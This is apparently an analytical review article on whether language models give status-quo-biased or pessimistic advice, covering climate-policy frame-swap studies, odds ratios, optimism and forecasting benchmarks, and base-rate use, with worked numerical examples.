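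The reverse is true of a patient who has done well on the new drug. A good adviser would therefore tell both patients to stay on their current treatment, and a simple frame swap would wrongly count this as status quo bias. A fair test needs patients whose experience doesn't yet indicate which drug suits them, such as people who started treatment yesterday.

An established drug also has a longer safety record. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including one case. Doctors may not discover the problem until many more people have taken the drug, which justifies some caution about a new treatment even when its trial results are better. For a drug still in trials, the low success rate is a further reason for caution.

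*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers should judge a bias by how well it performs in practice before trying to remove it. By that standard, a preference for the current treatment would do well when the treatment is working and badly when it has failed. If the older drug has done nothing for a patient after a fair trial, its 60% success rate no longer applies to that patient, and a recommendation to continue would need some other justification.

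## Tests of energy and climate advice

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada ran a large frame swap on climate policy and found that language models leaned strongly towards whatever was already in place. They published the results in *Environmental Research Communications* in 2026. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 7,548 queries about policy trade-offs, cars, home heating and recipes, and put each one to at least six of 11 models, for a total of 54,888 prompts.

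Only the policy trade-offs gave clear evidence of status quo bias. The result for cars is tentative, and the researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on heating or recipes.

### Policies that are new or already in place

In the first of two paired prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advises keeping it.

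Wynes and colleagues built 24 scenarios like this one by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the cost or benefit at stake from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented the plan as new in half the prompts and as existing in the other half. Each of six chatbots answered all 4,800 prompts, giving 28,800 responses. A separate AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

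The chatbots advised going ahead with about 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones. This 36-point gap is about twice the 17-point gap that Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in students, although the questions were very different.

Part of the gap could be reasonable, because an existing policy is a sign that somebody has already weighed the birds against the electricity. But that justification gets weaker as the loss grows. If the percentage always measures a loss caused by the plan, as it does in the turbine example, the chatbots must have backed at least 40% of the existing plans with losses above 50% to reach the 70% average, even if they backed all the others. It's hard to see why a pause that eliminates most of a wind farm's benefit should continue just because it is already in force.

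Two newer models, released in 2026, showed the same pattern, and the totals suggest that both answered the full set of policy prompts. Being newer therefore probably doesn't explain on its own why the newer models in Jhang's experiment ignored the status quo label. Jhang's random placement of the labels seems a better explanation.

Most of the 28,800 responses come from changing a single number in the same 24 scenarios, which cover only four topics, so the evidence is narrower than one might expect from the total. With four different topics, the gap might have been 20 points or 50.

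It is also unclear whether this lean would harm the climate. In the turbine example, rejecting a new pause protects the emissions savings, while keeping an existing pause gives some of them up. The same lean would presumably protect a carbon tax from repeal once a country had one. Wynes and colleagues argue that advice favouring the status quo hurts the climate by default, because current practices worldwide produce high emissions. That worry is fair for a country that has done little so far, but their result concerns change in general, not climate measures in particular.

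### Why the odds ratio is 7.5

DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, uses the study's most widely quoted number, describing the models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing it. This is a misreading, since 70% is only about twice 34%.

The 7.5 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 70% chance has odds of 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33, and a 34% chance has odds of 0.34 / 0.66 ≈ 0.52. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.5, still well below 7.5.

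The rest of the difference probably arises because the researchers' statistical model compares similar cases with each other instead of pooling all the answers. ScholarPeer reports that 6.2% of the variation was due to which chatbot was answering. Researchers usually get a figure like that from a logistic regression that gives each chatbot its own baseline. Such a model estimates how much the framing changes the odds when its other factors stay the same. If some dilemmas are much easier to accept than others, that odds ratio is larger than the one calculated from overall averages.

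The invented figures below show how this works. Half of the plans are costly and half are cheap.

| Plans | "Proceed" when new | "Proceed" when existing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 11% | 48% | 7.5 |
| Cheap | 57% | 91% | 7.6 |
| All together | 34% | 69.5% | 4.4 |

The framing multiplies the odds by about 7.5 for each kind of plan, but by only 4.4 when the odds are calculated from the average percentages. Averaging pulls the percentages towards the middle, where odds are less extreme. The real trade-offs ran from 1% to 100%, so the dilemmas very probably differed this much.

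The unclear responses could also contribute to the mismatch if the 70% and 34% are shares of all responses but the odds ratio compares only "proceed" with "backtrack".

Both odds ratios can be correct, but the gap of 36 percentage points is easier to use. If a councillor asked about 100 plans of this kind, calling them existing policies would change the advice on about 36 of them.

ScholarPeer takes the 6.2% as a sign that the lean is a shared habit of the chatbots. But if the figure comes from separate baselines, it measures how much the chatbots differed in their overall willingness to say "proceed", and the framing could still have moved one chatbot by 60 points and another by 10. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) provides better support for a shared habit, since it says that the models responded similarly.

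### Could a habit of answering "no" explain the gap?

The habit of answering "no" that Dolan describes could have produced the Waterloo result, depending on the wording of the questions about existing plans.

In the turbine example, the staffer asks whether to introduce the pause in one version and whether to repeal it in the other. A chatbot that answers "no" both times has advised against starting a new pause and against ending an existing one, which is the same pattern that status quo bias would produce.

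The habit of automatically answering "no" would only need to be moderately strong. For example, a model might do this on 36% of questions and, on the rest, back 53% of plans regardless of which option is already in place.

- New plans: it backs 0.64 × 53% ≈ 34%.
- Existing plans, when the question is about repeal: it backs 36% + 0.64 × 53% ≈ 70%.

These are the rates that Wynes and colleagues found, from a model with no status quo bias at all.

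The University of Waterloo gives a different account of the wording, in which the researchers asked whether to proceed with a plan and the models answered "yes" for 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. If the staffer had asked whether to continue the pause, a habit of answering "no" would have lowered both rates and could not have created the gap. The habit could still explain the results for any question about repeal. Asking about the same existing policies in both ways would show whether it does.

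The habit could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The researchers needed another model to sort the responses, which suggests that the chatbots could answer in their own words. Huang found that models' decisions in their own words closely matched their ratings of the options. A gap of 36 points also seems large for the habit to produce, since the habit varies widely between models and these models responded similarly.

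A model's tendency to agree with the user could either shrink or widen the gap. A staffer who asks about repealing a policy may seem to want it gone, so a model that tends to agree would recommend repeal, which would shrink the gap. The same tendency would widen the gap if the prompt presented the existing policy as the staffer's own work.

The design doesn't separate status quo bias from omission bias either, because existing policies stay in force if nobody acts. Separating them would require policies that lapse unless somebody renews them, like the bus contracts in the Edinburgh example.

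### Cars, heating and recipes

The everyday queries produced much weaker results. According to ScholarPeer, the chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car when the pretend user's old car was electric. Wynes and colleagues call this result tentative.

Even a firm result would be hard to interpret. Somebody who already drives an electric car probably has a way to charge it and knows whether the range is enough, so recommending another one may be good advice rather than bias. A cleaner test would give both users a home charger and the same daily drive, and explain that the old car belonged to a relative who chose it.

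Heat pumps, which use electricity to draw heat from the air or ground, made up 21% of the home heating recommendations, and 40% of the recommended recipes were vegetarian or vegan. These figures are hard to interpret without a standard for comparison. A heat pump may be the wrong choice for many of the homes in the queries, and a person asking for a dinner recipe has no status quo to keep or change.

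*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested how well several models could reproduce the choices of 561 people who had answered a survey about heating in the United Kingdom. In one part of the survey, each person chose six times between a gas boiler, a boiler that could later burn hydrogen, and a heat pump, with different costs, subsidies and emissions each time. In another part, they chose between a major retrofit of the home, a minor one and none.

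The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate, matching 77% of people's choices. Wang and colleagues found that the other models varied in social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that sounds best. In heating advice, that bias could plausibly favour the heat pump and hide a preference for the familiar boiler.

This tests imitation, so it can't show what the same models would advise. A model might overestimate how keen other people are on heat pumps and still tell its user to buy a boiler.

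### Electric cars and the market share yardstick

Wynes and colleagues also compared the electric share of the chatbots' car recommendations with the electric share of actual car sales. The chatbots were more likely to recommend an electric car to a user who claimed to be from Norway, where sales of new electric cars are very high, than to one from Canada. In both countries, however, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. Wynes told the University of Waterloo that this was true in almost every jurisdiction.

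Market share has some appeal as a benchmark for a model's car recommendations. Thousands of buyers have considered prices, chargers and the distances they drive, so their decisions reflect information that a short prompt leaves out. A model that consistently recommends electric cars less often than people buy them may be missing some of that information.

But good advice wouldn't necessarily match sales. Suppose electric cars are the best choice for 30% of buyers in one country and 90% in another, and sales match these shares exactly.

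| Adviser | Electric share of advice, first country | Electric share of advice, second country |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what suits each buyer | 30% | 90% |
| Knows only the country, and picks the likelier option | 0% | 100% |
| Relies on sales figures from several years ago | 15% | 75% |

An adviser who knows only which country a buyer lives in does best by always recommending the option most buyers there choose. In the first country, where 30% of buyers choose electric cars, that adviser never recommends one and is right 70% of the time. An adviser who recommended electric cars to a random 30% of buyers would be right only 58% of the time. So if an adviser recommends electric cars less often than people buy them in a country where most still buy petrol cars, that is weak evidence of bias.

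The Norwegian shortfall is more informative. If electric cars suit most buyers there, an adviser with little information should recommend them more often than people buy them. Status quo bias could explain why the chatbots recommended them less often, but so could old data. Electric car sales have risen quickly in many countries, and a model trained on text several years old would underestimate them, just as GPT-4 followed outdated hepatitis guidelines. Giving the model current prices and sales would help distinguish the two explanations.

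Sales can also be too low a standard, because buyers are biased too. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, 76% of homeowners with older boilers said they would choose another gas boiler if theirs broke down tomorrow, and 15% would consider a heat pump. The chatbots' 21% is higher, although the comparison is loose because considering a heat pump is different from recommending one and the two studies may concern different homes. Still, it shows how a model could recommend heat pumps at least as often as people buy them and be overly cautious.

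Some of those homeowners might choose differently with better information. In the Which? survey, more than two thirds of people with older heating systems had received no advice on replacing them. Among owners of new systems who had done some research, 44% had actively considered a heat pump. The figure was 85% among the 92 who had come across information about heat pumps, although people who already like the idea are more likely to find such information.

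Wynes prefers a third standard, based on how quickly households need to change to meet climate goals. This is a reasonable standard for advice, but it depends on a goal the user may not share. A model that recommends a cheaper petrol car to someone who asked for the cheapest car isn't showing status quo bias, whatever the car's effect on emissions.

A higher share of electric cars is not always better for the climate. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) points out that buying an electric car is not a high-impact step for someone who has no car, because living without a car saves more carbon than owning an electric one. If a chatbot talked that person out of buying any car, its share of electric cars would not rise, but emissions would be lower than if the person had bought one.

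The best test of advice is probably whether it suits the particular buyer, given costs, daily driving, access to a charger and the buyer's other priorities. Judging this for thousands of queries takes much more effort than looking up sales figures, which may be why researchers use sales instead.

### Small changes and green attitudes

In an older study, Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and colleagues looked at the size of the changes chatbots proposed when asked about the environment. They wrote 14 prompts about causes, consequences and solutions, and applied each to nine environmental problems, including climate change, deforestation and marine plastic. Three researchers separately put the questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude-Instant and Claude 2, which gave 1,512 responses. They then coded the responses for types of bias, using a list drawn from earlier research.

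Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) reports that the chatbots tended to propose incremental solutions and avoid radical ones that would upend the economic, social or political order. Van der Ven was surprised by how often they recommended public awareness and education, despite what he called overwhelming evidence that awareness campaigns don't work. The chatbots recommended changes by governments but rarely by businesses or investors. Newer chatbots were as biased as older ones.

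This fits the preference for small changes that Horton and colleagues found in the road safety question. A city that followed such advice might get a public information campaign about buses, and then perhaps a bus lane, but not a tram.

This study is weaker evidence of status quo bias than the Waterloo experiment, because the researchers didn't vary what was already in place. They also had to judge which solutions counted as incremental, and a small change can be the right one. A bus lane, for example, might bring most of the benefit of a tram at a tenth of the cost. The complaint about awareness campaigns is stronger because it is about whether they work, not how radical they are. Still, all four chatbots are now very old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

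A newer benchmark seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a survey the German government uses to track environmental attitudes. Seven questions measure affect, such as concern about the environment that future generations will inherit. Ten measure cognition, which here means how people think about issues such as resource use, not how many facts they know. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the models with 2,552 people who took the survey in 2024.

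Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both measures, and four scored below it on both. The difference was modest, since 22 models fell within one standard deviation of that average, a range that covers about 68% of Germans. Kunkel and colleagues also found that many models recommended behaviour that could cut a household's emissions substantially.

Green attitudes and status quo bias can coexist because the two tests measure different things. The German survey measures how much a model appears to value the environment. A frame swap measures how much its advice moves when the starting point changes. Two invented models illustrate the difference:

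| Model | Backs new environmental plans | Backs existing environmental plans | Average support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately green | 34% | 70% | 52% | 36 points |
| Very green | 59% | 95% | 77% | 36 points |

The second model is much greener on average, but its advice depends just as much on what is already in place.

Environmental values also don't settle many of the Waterloo dilemmas. Someone who cares about nature has a reason to protect migrating birds and a reason to keep the turbines running. When there are good arguments on both sides, a model could easily default to the existing policy. Attitude survey questions rarely create this conflict, because a model can agree that the environment matters without making a trade-off.

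The benchmark includes 11 questions that weigh environmental goals against money, on subjects from carbon dioxide to fresh water. Kunkel and colleagues asked the models how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does to society, in euros, and how much it should cost to emit one. Most models gave a price no higher than their estimate of the damage, and the price tended to be lower. The German Environment Agency estimates the damage at €300 a tonne, while most of the models' answers fell between €50 and €200.

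Eleven models gave figures of up to €100, roughly in line with the European Union's carbon market, where permits sold for an average of €73 in 2025. These figures may reflect a pull towards the existing price, a sensible allowance for what voters and industry will accept, or just the number that appears most often in text about carbon prices. Telling the models that the current price was €20 in one version and €200 in another would show how much the existing price affects their answers.

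The models' green attitudes are not very stable either. Kunkel and colleagues gave some models a role, such as chief financial officer or campaigner for an environmental charity, and in other prompts said that the user had that role. The models' scores shifted in both cases, including towards the views the user's role suggested. A model that appears greener than the average German by default may therefore sound more cautious when a finance director asks about closing a gas plant. This could look like status quo bias in a test that always uses the same role, which is a good reason for the Waterloo scenarios to use three.

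### Nuclear power, wind farms and transmission lines

If stories of cancelled and opposed projects bias advice, the effect should be easiest to find in advice about technologies with many such stories, like nuclear power. But no published study seems to have tested whether language models give biased advice on building nuclear plants. None of the experiments above included a decision about whether to build a wind farm or a transmission line either.

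The turbine dilemma comes closest, but it treats the turbines as a given, and the only question is whether they should pause for birds. Like other frame swaps, it can't detect pessimism about one technology, so a model could be far too pessimistic about wind farms and still give both of the answers in that example.

A test of advice about nuclear power has to separate bias from accurate pessimism. In Flyvbjerg's data, 55% of nuclear projects ran more than 50% over budget, compared with 2% of solar farms, so a model that recommended solar farms more often than reactors might only be reflecting that record. Better evidence of bias would be a model that was more pessimistic about reactors than the record justifies, and equally so in a country that already runs them and one that doesn't.

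One British project, EDRC's *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice*, is testing energy advice directly, though on smaller decisions. It plans to have at least three models advise consumers on cutting their bills, choosing a tariff, and shifting their electricity use to times when the grid has power to spare. It will measure how the information people give about themselves affects the quality of the advice. The project has already published an example in which a trivial change to a prompt altered ChatGPT's advice on heating appliances, so a test of advice on nuclear plants would need many phrasings of each question.

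## Success estimates, forecasts and stated base rates

If stories of failed projects make language models too pessimistic, the models should underestimate the chance that new ventures succeed. Tests of these estimates show whether a model has absorbed a skew from its training text, but mostly don't show whether the skew changes its advice. The tests so far have found no general pessimism, though the best-known one would miss the kind of error that a skewed record seems most likely to cause.

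### Asking about success and failure separately

Nobody knows the true chance that a particular shop's new website will make money, so it is hard to say whether a model's estimate is too low. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's own estimates with one another. It uses 60 short scenarios without statistics, ten each about study, business, everyday life, health habits, work projects and public policy. One policy scenario is about replacing buses with rail.

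A model reads a scenario and gives the chance of the good outcome, from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt, it reads the same scenario and gives the chance of the bad outcome. The two numbers should add up to 100, so Cho and Koshiyama calculate

gap = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

A positive gap counts as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance that the student would pass the exam and a 20% chance that the student wouldn't. The 20% implies an 80% chance of passing, 8 points more than the model's direct answer. The gap is therefore 72 + 20 − 100 = −8, which counts as pessimism.

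Its average gap across all scenarios was +10.0. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. In the policy scenarios, Sonnet's gap was −11.6 and GPT-5.4's was +11.0.

If failure stories had made models pessimistic in general, most of these gaps should have been negative, though the gap is a questionable measure of optimism.

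### What the gap measures

The gap rises when a model gives a higher probability to either outcome. A model that gives success 80% and failure 40% has a gap of +20, as does one that gives both 60%, although only the first model's estimates look optimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama report the two averages separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages the success estimate with the chance of success implied by the failure estimate.

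| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Gap | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54% | 51% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic even though both rated failure about 7 points more likely than success. In the combined column, they are no more optimistic than Sonnet, and all six models are within about 5 points of each other.

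The positive gaps seem to come largely from models overrating whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4-mini this way. The wording of a councillor's question therefore matters. GPT-5.4-mini's average estimate of the chance of failure was 56% when the question was about failure, but its answers about success implied only 43%.

The paper also concludes that Sonnet underestimates opportunities but judges risks almost accurately. It treats estimates close to 50% as accurate, but there is no evidence that 50% is the right answer for these scenarios.

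A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. The earlier reader who counted articles about trams would put success at 25% and failure at 75%, which gives a gap of zero even though the true success rate is 50%. The benchmark would miss this error, because detecting it requires events with known outcomes.

### The same models before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models that had only been through pretraining with the chat versions developers made from them. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

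| Model | Gap before post-training | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
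| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Before post-training, six gaps were positive and five were negative. Four of the five negative gaps came from models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, tiny by current standards. Learning from text alone evidently didn't push these models in one direction, though one might expect it to if failure stories dominated the text.

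Post-training lowered the gap in every Qwen model and raised it in every Llama model. Cho and Koshiyama suggest this is because Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness while Llama's rewarded helpfulness, which earlier research has linked to overconfidence. They haven't tested this explanation.

The figures from before post-training are unreliable for some models, because the two larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time and Mistral only 11%. A rise in the gap may also mean only that a model gives higher numbers for everything. Still, the comparison shows that developers can greatly change how a model answers these questions without changing its pretraining data.

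### Background sentences and recommendations

One sentence in the prompt can also change an estimate. Cho and Koshiyama added a sentence of good or bad news to their scenarios, such as that a startup's expenses were growing almost as fast as its revenue. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, good news raised the estimated chance of success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and bad news lowered it by 7 to 10.

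Some movement is reasonable, because the sentence is relevant information. If models gave bad news too much weight, it might have a larger effect than good news, but here its effect was smaller. However, the good and bad sentences may not have been equally strong.

Even a 7-point drop in the estimated chance of success can change a recommendation. In the decision rule example, the council should build the tram if its chance of success is above about 46%. A model that started with an estimate of 50% would fall below that threshold after one discouraging sentence. One article about a failed tram, found in a web search, might have a similar effect.

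The researchers also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. A warning like this could make a model's advice worse if the model was not already too optimistic.

In a small pilot in the paper's appendix, seven models gave recommendations instead of probabilities. For each of ten scenarios, each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend acting and, separately, how strongly it would recommend the alternative. The researchers applied the same formula to these ratings.

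| Model | Gap in probabilities | Gap in recommendations | Sum of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | −69.6 | 30 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | −60.3 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | −37.4 | 63 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | −24.1 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | −18.5 | 82 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 | −13.2 | 87 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | +5.5 | 106 |

Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative scores as caution about acting, but the scores show only that six of the models were reluctant to recommend either option. Llama's two ratings averaged just 15. Caution about acting would be an important finding, because it would mean that models can rate a venture's chances highly and still advise against it.

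The options offered may explain some of this reluctance. In one scenario, a council can either approve a bike lane proposal as written or shelve it for further study. An adviser who wanted the council to approve an amended version would rate both options low. But a model with a strong status quo bias might rate acting at 10 and not acting at 90, and because those ratings add up to 100, the gap would be zero. A test for caution would need to compare the two ratings directly.

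### Forecasts of scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI forecasts against what happened. The researchers collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, most of them from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and many of the rest from widely read AI papers. A language model turned these into questions about whether somebody would achieve a given result by a given date. The answer to 2,755 of the questions was yes. In another 3,656, the researchers changed a detail, for instance by raising a threshold, so that the answer became no.

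| Model | Answered "yes" when the answer was yes | Answered "yes" when the answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% |

Three models leaned towards "no", two leaned towards "yes", and DeepSeek R1 was close to balanced. All six probably learned from much of the same text, so a shared record of failures can't easily explain why they leaned in opposite directions.

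None of the models was good at telling real results from altered ones, and four of them answered "yes" slightly more often to the altered versions. The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.4's average confidence was 70%, but only 50% of its answers were right.

Given the same background evidence on 100 AI-related results, human participants answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. The participants were supposed to skip any result they recognised, but some may have partly remembered a few.

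These questions are a poor test of whether models underrate new ventures, because every one of them started from a published success, which leaves out research that came to nothing. The "no" answers are also less certain than the "yes" answers, since another team could have achieved a modified version of the result without the researchers noticing.

The models also forecast later dates for results than the actual ones. Wu and colleagues found that for results published after a model's training data ended, the median forecast was between 4 months late (Llama 3.3) and 26 months late (GPT-4o). This could be a sign of excessive caution about progress, but some of the lateness would appear anyway, because only forecasts of results that have already arrived can be checked this way. Suppose ten advances will arrive one a year over the next decade. A sensible forecaster who doesn't know their order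 might guess five years for each. If researchers check the forecasts after two years, only two advances will have arrived, and the forecasts for both will look far too late.

Questions about results that haven't happened yet avoid this problem, so they are fairer evidence. In April 2026, the best AI system scored 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using computers. The models were asked when a system would reach 83%. The correct answer was May 2026, and all of them gave a later date, though this is only one question.

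### Why expecting no change scores well

A forecaster who answered "no" to every question in the set built by Wu and colleagues would have been right 57% of the time, while the best of the six models was right 52% of the time. This is because 57% of the questions had altered details, which made "no" the correct answer. But always answering "no" often works outside this set too, because forecasting questions tend to ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and most such events don't happen in time.

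Suppose 100 cities are considering a tram and ten of them will open one within ten years. A forecaster who answers "no" for every city is right 90% of the time. One who gives every city a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster also gets a good Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

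0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But neither forecaster knows which ten cities will open a tram.

Expecting things to stay as they are can also be a mistake. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models a series of numbers that tends to return to its average and asked them to predict the next values. Smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash expected unusual values to last longer than they did. Larger models in the same families judged this about right. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

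Even an accurate forecast of no change isn't a reason to recommend no change. A city may fail to build a tram because it runs out of money or a new council cancels the scheme, and neither shows that the tram would have been worse than the existing buses.

An option that will probably fail can also be the better choice. Under the earlier decision rule, suppose the benefit of a successful tram is 200 instead of 100 and the other amounts stay the same. With a 30% chance of success, the tram is worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 40 − 5 = 27, while the buses are worth 20. A council that always keeps its buses because such trams will probably fail gives up an average of 7 per decision, even though its prediction of failure is right 70% of the time.

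Advice can also make its own forecast come true. If a model advises every city against a tram because most cities never build one, and the cities follow that advice, no trams will open and the model will have a perfect forecasting record.

### How well models forecast now

Older models tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes/no questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, GPT-4o's probabilities for "yes" were too high by 12 percentage points, Claude Sonnet's by 7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 14.

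This bias toward "yes" is evidence against a general tendency to predict that nothing will change, at least if "yes" usually means that something happened. It doesn't show that the forecasts are optimistic, because "yes" can mean a war or a new vaccine. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but Spiro argues that this would have made the models look more accurate and hidden some of the bias.

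Spiro also found that the three models made very similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A councillor who asked all three about a tram and got the same answer would therefore learn little more than by asking one.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The result depends on which bots are included, though, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

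Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are consistent with this. The institute announced in July that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts made by people, reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that some elite human forecasters had expected the benchmark's design to favour an early AI win for reasons unrelated to forecasting ability.

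These comparisons measure accuracy and don't report calibration separately. Still, bots that leaned heavily towards "no" or "yes" would be unlikely to tie with professionals. Most of the top systems are specialised forecasters, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general chatbots about six months behind them in November.

Advice also needs conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly don't test. A councillor wants to know what will happen if the city builds the tram and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. They are hard to check because nobody will see how the option the city rejects would have turned out. A model could match the best forecasters on whether Edinburgh's extension will open by 2040 and still be badly wrong about how much difference the tram would make to the city.

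### Whether models use the base rates they are given

If a skewed record has distorted a model's estimate of how often trams succeed, the simplest remedy is to put the true rate in the prompt. Cho and Koshiyama included 15 questions with a stated or easily calculated probability, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model gave the right number, and the gap fell to zero.

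That shows that models can repeat a base rate, but a councillor considering a real tram project needs advice that combines the base rate with local facts. The 15 questions gave the models no reason to move away from the stated rate. They were also separate from the 60 scenarios, so the researchers didn't add a base rate to any scenario that had produced a gap.

People often get this wrong through base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its details and ignoring how common the outcome is. Suppose an engineering review gives a warning for 80% of the projects that will run more than 50% over budget, and wrongly gives one for 20% of the others. An adviser who neglects base rates would conclude that any project with a warning has an 80% chance of a large overrun. The correct chance depends on the type of project:

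| Project type | Base rate of a large overrun | Correct chance after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 2% | 8% |
| Rail | 27% | 60% |
| Nuclear power | 55% | 83% |

The mistake harms the technology with the best record by far the most, so an adviser could be much too pessimistic about solar farms without having encountered a single story about a failed one.

*CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that both people and models do better with counts than with percentages. Expressed as counts, the rail figures are that 27 of 100 projects overrun badly, and about 22 of those 27 get a warning. About 15 of the other 73 get one too, so about 22 of 37 warnings are correct, or about 60%.

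More capable models seem to handle probability better. Bini and colleagues asked several models ten classic questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Newer models are far more advanced, and those in Jhang's status quo test responded sensibly to informed advice, so models may now rarely ignore a clearly stated base rate outright.

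Weighing several pieces of evidence is harder for models. Cho and Koshiyama tested whether a model's estimate moves in the right direction as the evidence in a scenario gets stronger. In English, the estimates of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases.

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, found that background material improved forecasts much less than it first appeared to. They gave seven models 40 questions that had been settled after the models' training data ended. With no background, the models gave the correct outcome an average probability of 52%. A full briefing from another language model that didn't know the outcome raised this to 57%. When the model writing the briefing knew the outcome but had been told not to reveal it, the figure was 69%.

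The writer who knew the outcome may have chosen facts that pointed towards it, or the other writer may have had weaker evidence. If selection was the cause, it is a problem for advice based on past projects, because anyone writing about a failed tram afterwards knows how it ended and may choose details that make the failure look inevitable. A model that reads such accounts could learn to treat ordinary difficulties, like moving pipes under a street, as signs that a project will fail, even though successful projects had them too.

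A model with accurate probabilities can still give skewed advice. Bini and colleagues also used two questions from a 1979 study. In the first, a person has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure extra $500 and a 50% chance of an extra $1,000. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the sure $500 in the first and gamble in the second.

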